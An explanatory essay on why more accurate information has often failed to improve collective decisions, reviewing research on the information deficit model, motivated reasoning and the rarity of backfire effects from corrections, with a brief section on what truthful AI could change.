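# Why more accurate information has often failed to improve collective decisions, and what this means for truthful AI

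## Why was better information expected to improve collective decisions?

The information deficit model is the view that people decide badly because they lack facts, and that giving them the facts would fix this. It covers private choices, such as whether to vaccinate a child, and collective decisions, which a group makes together and which bind all its members, such as election results, laws and town budgets. Critics coined the name, and hardly anyone has argued for the model under it. But school curricula, public information campaigns, fact-checking and transparency programmes have relied on something like it for decades. On its face the model makes sense, since residents who do not know that their tap water contains lead have no reason to vote for new pipes.

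### Origins of the model

Hochschild, in *If Democracies Need Informed Voters, How Can They Thrive While Expanding Enfranchisement?*, quotes Benjamin Franklin, who wrote in 1749 that nothing did more for a country's wisdom, riches and strength than the proper education of its youth. Modern political scientists mostly agree that democracy needs knowledgeable citizens. But Delli Carpini and Keeter (1996), in *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, found Americans no better or worse informed than half a century earlier, despite dramatic changes in their society. The usual remedy was to give citizens better information. In *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, Delli Carpini writes that a whole volume of research on election campaigns assumes that an informed public is crucial to democracy and that engaging, accessible campaign communication is the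 way to get one.

Scholars of civic education predicted, more specifically, that more lessons on the constitution would make citizens more tolerant. Since the 1950s, surveys had found that Americans with more schooling were more willing to grant free speech and other civil liberties to unpopular groups. Green, Aronow and colleagues (2011) recount in *Does Knowledge of Constitutional Principles Increase Support for Civil Liberties?* that researchers most often attributed this to what schooling teaches about politics and the constitution.

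In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, written by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group argued that better public understanding of science would raise national prosperity and the quality of public and private decisions. A citizen choosing between rival interest groups on acid rain or nuclear power needs some factual background and some ability to judge the evidence. Surveys then seemed to measure how far the public fell short. Jane Gregory, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, reports that over a third of respondents thought the Sun circles the Earth, and that 46 percent had no idea whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. By 1993 the British government had made public understanding of science a matter of policy.

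The sociologist Brian Wynne introduced the phrase "deficit model" in May 1988, in a draft paper attacking it. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, separates two claims that critics have put under the label. One is that experts should impart knowledge to a public that has none of its own to offer, and the other is that people who know more science will think better of it. Nerlich found no clear endorsement of either in the 1985 report by Bodmer's group. That is a fair defence on attitudes, but the report did make a claim about decisions. It said that wider understanding would not automatically bring consensus but would bring "more informed, and therefore better" decision-making.

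The physicist John Ziman was a member of that group. After a research programme that followed the report, he concluded that public ignorance alone could not explain the results, because people take in scientific knowledge as part of their lives, from other people who have interests of their own. In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the deficit model and called for dialogue with the public instead. The Royal Society returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026 and described that shift as pivotal. Critics of the model had not shown that people want less information, however, and the Royal Society also reports that three-fifths of people in a 2025 British survey felt they heard too little about science.

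International donors were also applying this reasoning to government. *Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?* (Lieberman, Posner and Tsai, 2014) describes the expectation that citizens who learned how well or badly their schools and clinics performed would press officials, and that services would then improve and poverty would fall. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such projects. Some citizens did lack this information. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in Dar es Salaam in which 80 percent of parents with children in primary school did not know how the school had done in the latest national examinations.

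### From a published fact to a collective decision

Suppose that a laboratory finds lead in a town's water, and that the town must vote on whether to replace its pipes. For the finding to improve that decision, eight things have to happen:

1. The finding is available: the laboratory publishes it.
2. It reaches the residents.
3. They believe it.
4. They still remember it when the vote comes, months later.
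5. It changes their opinion about the pipes, and not only their knowledge of the water.
6. It changes their actions: they turn out, and vote accordingly.
7. The group combines its members' judgements well, so that what many of them know shows up in the result.
8. The town council acts on the result and replaces the pipes.

If each step in this town succeeds with probability 0.8, given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all eight succeed is $0.8^8$, or about 17 percent. The finding is therefore lost about five times out of six, even though no single step goes badly wrong.

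| Chance of success at each step | All eight steps | If belief (step 3) were certain | If steps 1 to 4 were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 48% | 66% |
| 80% | 17% | 21% | 41% |
| 70% | 6% | 8% | 24% |

The numbers are invented, and real steps differ in how much they lose. But the arithmetic explains why a large improvement at one step can yield so little at the end, and why one very weak step limits the final result however good the others are. For example, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reports that in the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Even if the fact-check had persuaded everyone who read it, the other 97 percent of the article's audience would still have missed it.

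The social psychologist William McGuire drew up an earlier list of this kind, which covers only individuals. He divided persuasion into twelve steps, from exposure to a message to lasting habit, each dependent on all the earlier ones; The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarizes the scheme. In medicine, *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (Scott and Glasziou, 2012) describes a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between published research and the patient, starting with a doctor who knows of the research and ending with a patient who keeps to the treatment. It reports that, on average, doctors and patients routinely follow no more than a third of evidence-based guideline recommendations. A loss of only 15 percent at each of the seven steps would produce that figure. Adherence is this low even though medical professionals train for years to use evidence, and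 doctor and patient mostly want the same thing.

Lieberman and colleagues studied whether telling parents in rural Kenya how well their children were learning led the parents to act, and if not, why. In 2011 volunteers from Uwezo, an East African education initiative, tested children at home in reading and arithmetic, gave parents the results on the spot and left materials on how to help their children learn. About three months later the researchers compared 146 of these households with 200 in similar villages outside the programme. They found no detectable difference in what parents did at home, at school or in public life. They suggest that information leads to action only under nine conditions. People must understand it, learn something new from it, care about the issue, think it is their own job to act, know what to do and have the skills to do it. They must also expect officials to respond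 and neighbours to join in, and they must not already be doing all they can.

One weakness in Kenya seems to have been that the scores told many parents little that was new, since 60 percent of those who remembered them said they were about what they had expected. Another was that Uwezo set the test at the level of second-year pupils but gave it to children up to sixteen. More than half passed every part, including many who were probably far behind for their age, so a correct score could give a parent a false impression. The test's level cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Lieberman and colleagues still found no effect when they looked separately at parents of children under ten, most of whom failed.

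Better information does sometimes improve collective decisions. The same researchers cite a newspaper campaign in Uganda that publicized how local officials handled school grants, after which enrolment and test scores rose strongly. They also cite a study of India in which state governments responded more aggressively to food shortages where newspaper circulation was higher. Officials may have acted because they expected readers to notice, in which case information improved their decisions without first changing many votes.

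### Beliefs, choices and collective decisions

More accurate beliefs can improve individual choices without improving collective decisions, though people often treat all three as one thing. In the example of the lead pipes, beliefs improve at steps 3 and 4, individual choices at steps 5 and 6, and the collective decision only after that. In a study of community radio in Benin, which Lieberman and colleagues summarize, parents with better access to radio bought more books and paid more for private tuition, but took no greater part in community efforts to improve the schools. Buying a book may well be the better choice for a single family, because it helps the child at once and depends on nobody else, but it does not improve the school.

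Accurate beliefs are also the easiest of the three to measure, because a researcher can mark the answers. It is less obvious how to mark a collective decision when group members want different things.

Some questions have known right answers. A group's forecast or estimate can be checked against the actual result, and DNA evidence may test a jury's verdict years later. Most political questions involve values as well as facts, so checking accuracy evaluates only part of the decision. Asking members whether they would make the same choice again, once they know how it turned out, evaluates more of the decision. But people also regret reasonable choices that turned out badly by chance, and they may defend a choice because they made it.

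If a group has stated its goal, an outsider can check whether the result meets that goal without sharing it. A council that lowers speed limits to cut road deaths has failed by its own standard if as many people die as would have died anyway. If the members cannot agree on a goal, an outsider can still judge the procedure by whether the people affected had a hearing, votes counted equally, and the relevant evidence was available. A fair procedure can still lead to a foolish decision, so it is best to say which standard one is using.

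The Royal Society used a looser standard in 1985. It claimed that decisions made with an adequate understanding of the issues are likely to be better than decisions made without it, though not that they would be "right". This is reasonable as a claim about the odds, but it is circular as a test. If a decision counts as better because it is informed, no experiment could find that information had failed to improve it.

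### How to read the evidence

The best tests of the deficit model are randomized experiments, in which chance decides who receives the information. Green and colleagues ran one with more than 1,000 students in 59 classrooms at ten American high schools. Thirty classes were assigned 21 extra lessons on the Bill of Rights within their civics course. The other 29, the control group, had civics as usual. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ on average only in the lessons.

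Students who had taken the lessons answered 1.22 more questions correctly out of 15 than the control group, a standardized effect size of 0.49. Researchers calculate this figure by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, so that they can compare results across tests with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 puts the average treated student ahead of about 69 percent of the control group. The 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts for chance in sampling, runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.5 answers. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Two years later the gain had shrunk to 0.2 answers, with an interval that includes zero.

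Support for civil liberties did not change in any of the three surveys. Yet in the same surveys, students who knew more about civil liberties supported them more, with a correlation of 0.30 in the first year (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Someone who saw only that correlation would have concluded that teaching the constitution builds tolerance. A popular way of estimating what an informed public would want is to predict everyone's opinions from those of the best-informed survey respondents. This method assumes that well-informed people think differently because of their knowledge, but added knowledge did not change students' support in these classrooms. The questions about support were few and noisy, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

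The same caution applies to every finding of "no effect". The Kenyan study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, roughly the size of the knowledge gain from those 21 civics lessons. The researchers concede that a larger sample might have revealed a smaller effect.

Studies of voting usually report changes in percentage points. If support for a mayor goes from 40 to 44 percent, it has risen by four percentage points, or by 10 percent relative to where it started.

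A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Publication bias often makes that estimate too high, because studies that find an effect are published more easily than studies that find none. Preregistration is a partial remedy. Researchers record their hypotheses, measures and methods of analysis before they see the data, so they cannot search afterwards for the analysis that looks best. Dunning and colleagues planned seven voter information trials together and completed six. They preregistered the meta-analysis, committed to publishing the results whatever they were, and found no overall effect on how people voted. With about 24,000 observations, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the votes of 5 people in every 100, but they could have missed a change of one or two in 100, which is enough to decide a close election.

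### What a truthful machine could repair

AI systems that answer anyone's questions at any hour have given the deficit model a new form. Truthful AI, meaning a system that avoids stating falsehoods, would mainly improve the supply of accurate answers, and belief in them if people trust the system. That trust is not assured, since the Royal Society reports that the British public is very polarised about the benefits and risks of AI. A chatbot that people consult just before a vote might also help accurate information reach them and help them remember it. If it made all four steps certain, the chance of a better decision in the middle row of the table would rise from 17 to 41 percent. That is a large gain, but the finding would still fail to improve the decision more often than not. The remaining losses occur among people who already know the fact, and in the councils and ministries that answer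 to them.

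## Do people reject facts because they dislike them?

Accurate information can improve people's decisions only if they believe it. A popular explanation for disbelief is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one it supports. If this is common and strong, better facts will do the least for people with the most mistaken beliefs. Experiments show that people judge welcome evidence more favorably than unwelcome evidence, but it has been much harder to show that they do so because of what they want to be true.

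### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the theory its modern form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Directional goals influence which memories people search for and which rules they use to judge evidence. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than their failures, yet feel that they have reviewed their record impartially.

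On this theory, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer, so strong enough evidence against it should stop them. Kunda also describes an objection that nearly discredited the idea in the 1970s: people may draw a self-serving conclusion because their earlier beliefs make it seem more plausible, not because they want it. This objection is still central to the debate.

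The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked for directional goals in political reasoning. Their paper *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students gave their views on gun control and affirmative action. The researchers repeatedly told them to be even-handed, since they would have to explain the issues to other students.

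In one task, students saw a list of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, and could open eight. The third of students who knew most about politics took 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. In another task, all students read the same four arguments for a policy and four against. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge rated their own side's arguments as stronger, and spent 25 to 50 percent longer on the other side's. When students listed their thoughts, they wrote far more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were hostile. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people scrutinized arguments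 they disagreed with for longer, rebutted them more and rated them lower.

After reading this balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of students held views about 27 percent more extreme than before. The samples were small, with only about 40 students in that third of each, and earlier attempts to measure polarization directly had mostly failed. But the result was hard to reconcile with the information deficit model, because the best-informed students showed the most bias.

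### The motivated numeracy experiment

Skill with numbers might have the same effect as political knowledge. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. They first used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw one small table of results from a made-up study and had to say what it showed.

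For some people the study was about a new cream for skin rashes. For others it was about cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same in both stories, and the researchers swapped the column headings at random, so that the right answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it did harm. This is one of the four versions:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
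|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75 percent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84 percent), so comparing proportions shows that cities with a ban did better. A hasty reader concludes that the ban made things worse, either because crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in only 75, or because 223 is more than 107. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59 percent of participants got it wrong.

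When the table was about a skin cream, numeracy helped people regardless of their politics, and 75 percent of the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly. When it was about a gun ban, only 57 percent of the top tenth did, and numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people, with seven correct answers on the test, were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if it favoured their side. For people with three correct answers, the gap was 25 points.

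Kahan and colleagues explain this by what each person stands to gain or lose. One citizen's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on the law or on crime, but a citizen whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust. Each person may therefore be better off believing what their group believes, even though everyone is worse off when the whole country does so. On this account, highly numerate people in the experiment accepted the easy wrong answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic when they did not. The researchers add that very few facts become signs of group membership in this way; Americans do not split by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

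### What the replications found

The original estimate of a 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the data were compatible with an amplification as small as 4 points or as large as 36. In an early challenge, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people generally favoured readings of the data that suited their views, but did not find that more numerate people did so to a greater degree. Kahan and Peters replied that such failures to find the effect might come from using small samples of easily recruited people who do not represent ordinary Americans.

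Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to meet that objection by using a panel drawn at random from the American population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. The 2,355 participants each read a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. More numerate people did better, and their advantage was almost the same whether or not the right answer suited their politics (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. The original experiment had found a larger gap among more numerate people, but the difference between the two halves here could be due to chance.

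Other studies mostly agree. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the effect, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans.

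A smaller bias remains, and numeracy makes it neither better nor worse. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics (confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). A bias of this size matters in a close vote, but it is far too small to show that the public cannot take in inconvenient facts. It also gives no reason to fear that teaching people to handle numbers will divide them further.

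### Bayes' rule and the identification problem

Even the 9-point gap does not prove that people believe what they wish. To see why, one needs a standard for how an unbiased person would respond to evidence. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Let $H$ be a claim and $E$ a piece of evidence. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

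Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the probability they give it afterwards. $P(E \mid H)$ is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true.

Suppose that two people read a study which finds that crime fell after a gun ban. Both think that such a finding has a 60 percent chance of appearing if bans work and a 20 percent chance if they do not. A supporter of bans starts out 80 percent sure that they work, and a sceptic 20 percent sure. For the sceptic, the rule gives

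$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 43\%$$

The same calculation raises the supporter's estimate from 80 to 92 percent. Both people treated the study the same way, but they still disagree about whether bans work.

The two readers may also disagree about whether the study is sound. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the researchers botched it, and that a botched study reports a fall in crime half the time, whether or not bans work. The finding surprises the sceptic, who therefore has more reason than the supporter to suspect a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic now gives the study a 36 percent chance of being sound, and the supporter gives it 51 percent. The sceptic's confidence that bans work rises only from 20 to 28 percent. Neither reader wanted a particular answer, yet an experimenter would see each of them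 rate evidence that fits their views more highly, much as the students at Stony Brook did.

People may reject news because they dislike it or because they find it surprising. The same behaviour fits both explanations, so observing it cannot identify the cause, which is known as the identification problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experimental designs often fail for this reason. An experimenter can randomly assign Republicans to read good or bad news about gun control. But the news they dislike is usually also the news they have most reason to find surprising, so randomizing the news does not separate the effect of dislike from the effect of surprise.

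In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) discuss an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have rejected the message because they disliked it, or they may have wanted the truth as much as anyone but had little confidence in climate scientists. If people dislike the conclusion, a communicator has to make it less threatening, but if they doubt the source, the communicator has to find evidence that meets their standards.

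Little, in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves that, in a natural model of belief, for every person with directional motives there is an unbiased person with different priors who would end up with identical beliefs after any evidence. Even a carefully designed comparison of how Democrats and Republicans respond to information therefore cannot reveal motivated reasoning or rule it out. Motivated reasoning and Bayesian inference can also work together. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, builds a computational model of motivated reasoning on earlier accounts of Bayesian inference.

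### Opposed groups usually move together

Under Bayes' rule, two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, as the sceptic and the supporter did. The political scientist Alexander Coppock found this pattern repeatedly in the survey experiments he describes in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). People on opposite sides of an issue shifted towards the information they had read, by similar and usually small amounts. Nyhan, who reviewed this work along with studies of corrections, also reports that parallel change is common and that backfire effects, in which people move away from the information, are extremely rare.

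This is good evidence against the idea that partisans ignore the other side's facts. Little's proof implies that it cannot rule out a role for motives, since a person may give unwelcome evidence too little weight and still move in the right direction. The two sides also may not end up any closer to agreement. If both move five points in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same, and someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the information had no effect.

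### Designs that try to isolate the motive

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. He defends a way of testing for it that is close to the design of the numeracy experiment. Researchers hold a piece of evidence fixed, vary what it implies, and see whether people change the weight they give it. This rules out differences in the evidence itself as an explanation for any change, but people's prior beliefs could also explain it, because they affect how surprising each version is.

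Stagnaro and colleagues tried to address this by also measuring what people already believed about each policy. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. That favours some form of motivated reasoning, although survey answers capture prior beliefs only roughly. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports a different result. Among 1,000 American adults recruited online, numeracy increased bias towards what people already thought about gun control, but not towards their party. Those participants were right only half the time overall, no better than chance, so neither numeracy finding deserves much weight.

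In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) asked people for estimates on subjects such as crime, immigration, climate change and racial discrimination. He used each person's median belief, the figure they thought was as likely to be too low as too high. A source of unknown honesty then told them either that the true figure was higher or that it was lower. Since each person thought the two messages equally likely to be true, an unbiased person could learn nothing from the message about whether the source was honest. But people trusted the source more when the message suited their politics.

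Different priors cannot explain that result, so it is the best evidence that political motives distort judgement at all. Its drawback is that nobody in ordinary life gets news as a bare statement that their best guess is too low.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with realistic information. They used another property of Bayes' rule, that the order in which a person receives evidence should not affect their final belief. If partisanship biases how people interpret arguments, learning which party backs a proposal should have more effect if it comes before the arguments than after.

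In the first experiment, Americans read about real ballot measures, each shown with supporters from one party or the other and some reasons for or against it. People gave their own party's endorsement more than twice as much weight as a reason in favour. But seeing the endorsement first made no difference, and people did not remember the reasons that matched it any better. They may simply have treated the endorsement as a useful clue about whether they would like the measure.

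### Inattention as a rival explanation

Many people may hold false beliefs because they have not thought about them. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue this in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019). They measured how readily people stop to think with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored higher were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. If people used reasoning to defend their side, high scorers should have been more likely to believe false headlines that favored it.

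That is a correlation, and reflective people differ from others in many ways. But Nyhan also describes experimental evidence that people encouraged to deliberate believed fewer false headlines than people who had to answer at once. Repetition also makes a headline seem more accurate, apparently because people take familiarity as a sign of truth. Neither effect requires anyone to want the headline to be true.

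If lack of effort is the main problem, making evidence easier to read should reduce the political gap. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this with a table on whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism in German towns. In their first experiment, 974 British residents attempted the problem, then saw it again with instructions for the calculation. The instructions reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers printed the calculated percentages in the table, which reduced the bias substantially. Yu and Opfer likewise found that drawing the numbers as lines raised accuracy by 75 percent, whether or not people liked the answer.

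Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning have two good replies. Nyhan points out that a headline takes only a moment to read, while an engaging article on a heated issue may provoke the effortful defence that Kunda described. Thaler notes that laziness cannot explain the results of an experiment in which there was nothing to work out. Laziness and motivated reasoning also fit together fairly well as explanations. When a table is hard to read, people fall back on what they already believe or would like to believe, and when the answer is plain, most of them accept it. This is consistent with Kunda's theory, in which people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want.

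### Arguing and holding office

Little and Nunnari did find motivated reasoning in their second experiment, which left the parties out. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot measure. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the measure than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent, so having a side to argue seems to have changed how they read the information. The researchers tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than the voters most of this research has studied.

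In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures on how satisfied users were with public and private providers of services such as schools, and asked which provider did better. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when these conflicted with their views on private provision. A politician who has long thought that private schools do better has some reason to doubt a table that shows the opposite, so this result alone does not show that politicians misread the figures because they disliked them. But the researchers also varied the amount of evidence. They expected more evidence to make the politicians rely less on their existing attitudes, as it should for an unbiased reader. Instead, the politicians relied on those attitudes even more.

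## Do corrections make people believe falsehoods more strongly?

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction can leave some people more convinced of a falsehood than they would otherwise have been, which they called a backfire effect. Later experiments, including some of their own, suggest that this is very rare. If it were common, fact-checkers would often do harm, and so would a chatbot that contradicted its users.

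### The original experiments

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, describe experiments from 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a political figure made a false or misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, read versions that also corrected the claim. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale.

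In the best-known experiment, 130 students read about a 2004 speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. Some also read a correction saying that, according to an official US report, Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Among the 33 conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32 percent of those who did not read it. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 13 percent and 22 percent.

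A second correction backfired in 2006, this one of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservative students, 36 percent of those who saw no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67 percent of those who saw one. Among other students, agreement was about the same with or without the correction.

The corrections did not backfire in the other three experiments. A correction stating that Bush had not banned stem cell research changed the beliefs of conservatives and centrists, but not liberals. A correction about the motives for the war in Afghanistan had no significant effect, and Nyhan and Reifler mention it only in a footnote. When they repeated the Iraq experiment with a new article and a simpler question, the correction worked on conservatives.

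To explain the two backfires, they suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information may think of so many objections that they end up with more reasons for their view than before. They doubted that distrust of the media was the cause, since a distrustful reader should simply ignore a correction. In the 2006 experiments, it also made no difference whether the article carried the name of the New York Times or Fox News.

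One weakness of the Iraq result is the small number of conservatives. A rough calculation from the percentages gives the 32-point difference a margin of error of about 33 points either way, although the researchers' own analysis, which used all 130 students and the full response scale, gave a clearer result.

The other is the wording of the question. Students rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam Hussein had managed to hide or destroy the weapons just before US forces arrived. A student who accepted that nobody had found any weapons could still agree, because the statement explains why. Other researchers had treated the belief that Iraq hid its weapons as an interpretation of the facts, but Nyhan and Reifler counted it as a misperception because the best evidence contradicted it.

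### How two results became a general law

Nyhan and Reifler concluded only that corrections "can sometimes" increase misperceptions in the group most likely to hold them. They also wrote that people accept unwelcome conclusions when the evidence is plentiful or clear enough.

Press coverage soon left out these limits. In July 2010 the Boston Globe published an essay called "How facts backfire", subtitled "Researchers discover a surprising threat to democracy: our brains". Nyhan (2010) reproduced its opening on his blog in *Boston Globe article on correcting misperceptions*. In 2021 he also quoted ABC News, which had summarized the research as showing that when facts contradict our beliefs, they "are either ignored or twisted to support our positions". He identified two common misreadings of the research: that all corrections are counterproductive, and that backfire is the main reason misperceptions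 last.

The second was appealing because it seemed to explain why some false beliefs last. Nyhan cites a 2015 poll in which 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But a false belief can also last because few people see the correction or because people forget it.

Scholars helped to spread the idea. By November 2016, other academic works had cited the paper 462 times, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). Even a review critical of the idea, *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), overstated one of the paper's results. It describes a backfire among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, a group Nyhan and Reifler had looked at separately in 2006. The group had only about eight people. The correction failed to persuade them, but their apparent movement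 in the wrong direction was not statistically significant.

The misreading gave fact-checkers a reason to doubt their own work. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reviewed the existing evidence in *Does the “backfire effect” exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?*, which describes the worry that correcting a claim will only make people believe it more.

### The search for more cases

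Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter set out to learn which issues made corrections backfire among liberals and which among conservatives. They told Poynter that they chose the most controversial politicians and statements they could find, and ran experiments during the 2016 presidential primaries. An early draft of their paper covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. Corrections backfired only on the issue of Iraq's weapons, and the effect disappeared when they replaced a convoluted survey question with a simpler one.

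The version they published in 2019 covered five experiments, 52 issues and about 10,100 people, and reported no correction that backfired. On about 80 percent of the issues, people's response to the correction varied with their ideology, but people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts.

A direct replication of another study also failed. In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler reported a backfire among people worried about the side effects of vaccines. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, used the same methods and questions about flu vaccines and found none.

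Nyhan and Reifler welcomed the challenge and worked with Wood and Porter on two further experiments during the 2016 campaign, reported in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* They designed both to provoke as much resistance as possible. In the first, people read about Donald Trump's convention speech, which described an America of rising crime. Some versions added FBI figures showing that crime had fallen over the long term. Others followed the figures with a real reply from Trump's campaign chairman, who questioned the statistics, and one also included his suggestion that the FBI could not be trusted. In the second, people who had been encouraged to watch a presidential debate read, that same night, a fact-check of Trump's claims about jobs.

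The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate in both experiments, even among Trump's supporters and after the campaign chairman's attack. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, later found that fact-checks of the myth of widespread fraud in the 2020 election also made Trump supporters' views more accurate, although partisan feeling on that issue was at least as strong.

### Does repeating a myth spread it?

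All these experiments concern worldview backfire, in which people supposedly defend a belief because a correction threatens their politics or values. Psychologists have also proposed familiarity backfire, which doesn't depend on wanting to defend a belief. A notice that apricot seeds do not cure cancer has to mention the seeds and the cure together. If readers later remember the pairing but forget the "not", the notice may have spread the myth.

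Corrections could plausibly strengthen belief in a falsehood by repeating it, since repetition makes uncorrected claims seem truer. This idea led to advice against repeating falsehoods at all. *Misinformation and Fact checking*, a report with guidance for journalists, lists repeating false claims and using negations among the practices likely to make misperceptions worse.

The evidence that corrections strengthen false beliefs was thin. It came mainly from an unpublished study in which people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they remembered many of the myths as facts and had a lower opinion of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Other researchers tested several ways of correcting flu-vaccine myths, including that flyer, and found that every method reduced misconceptions a week later. The myths-and-facts format reduced them most, and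 the version that avoided repeating the myths reduced them least.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested corrections of falsehoods that readers had never heard, the case in which familiarity should do the most damage. The researchers chose obscure claims, half of them true and half false, like "The national animal of Scotland is the unicorn" (which is true). One group saw the claims, another saw only fact-checks, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The fact-checks repeated each claim with just the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", because an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember. A week later, the researchers measured belief mainly through questions whose answers would depend on whether a person accepted the claim.

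In the first of three experiments in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had seen only the corrections reasoned more in line with the false claims than people who had seen nothing, but the sample of 371 was smaller than the researchers had intended. The second experiment was a preregistered attempt to reproduce the result, and the third varied how much else people had to attend to while reading. Together, the three experiments, with 1,718 participants, provided substantial evidence against familiarity backfire, the idea that repeating a false claim in order to correct it makes people believe it more.

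*Correcting vaccine misinformation* also failed to replicate an earlier result in which showing vaccine myths beside facts seemed to increase belief in the myths. Repeating the myth may even help, because readers who see it next to the correction can notice that the two conflict.

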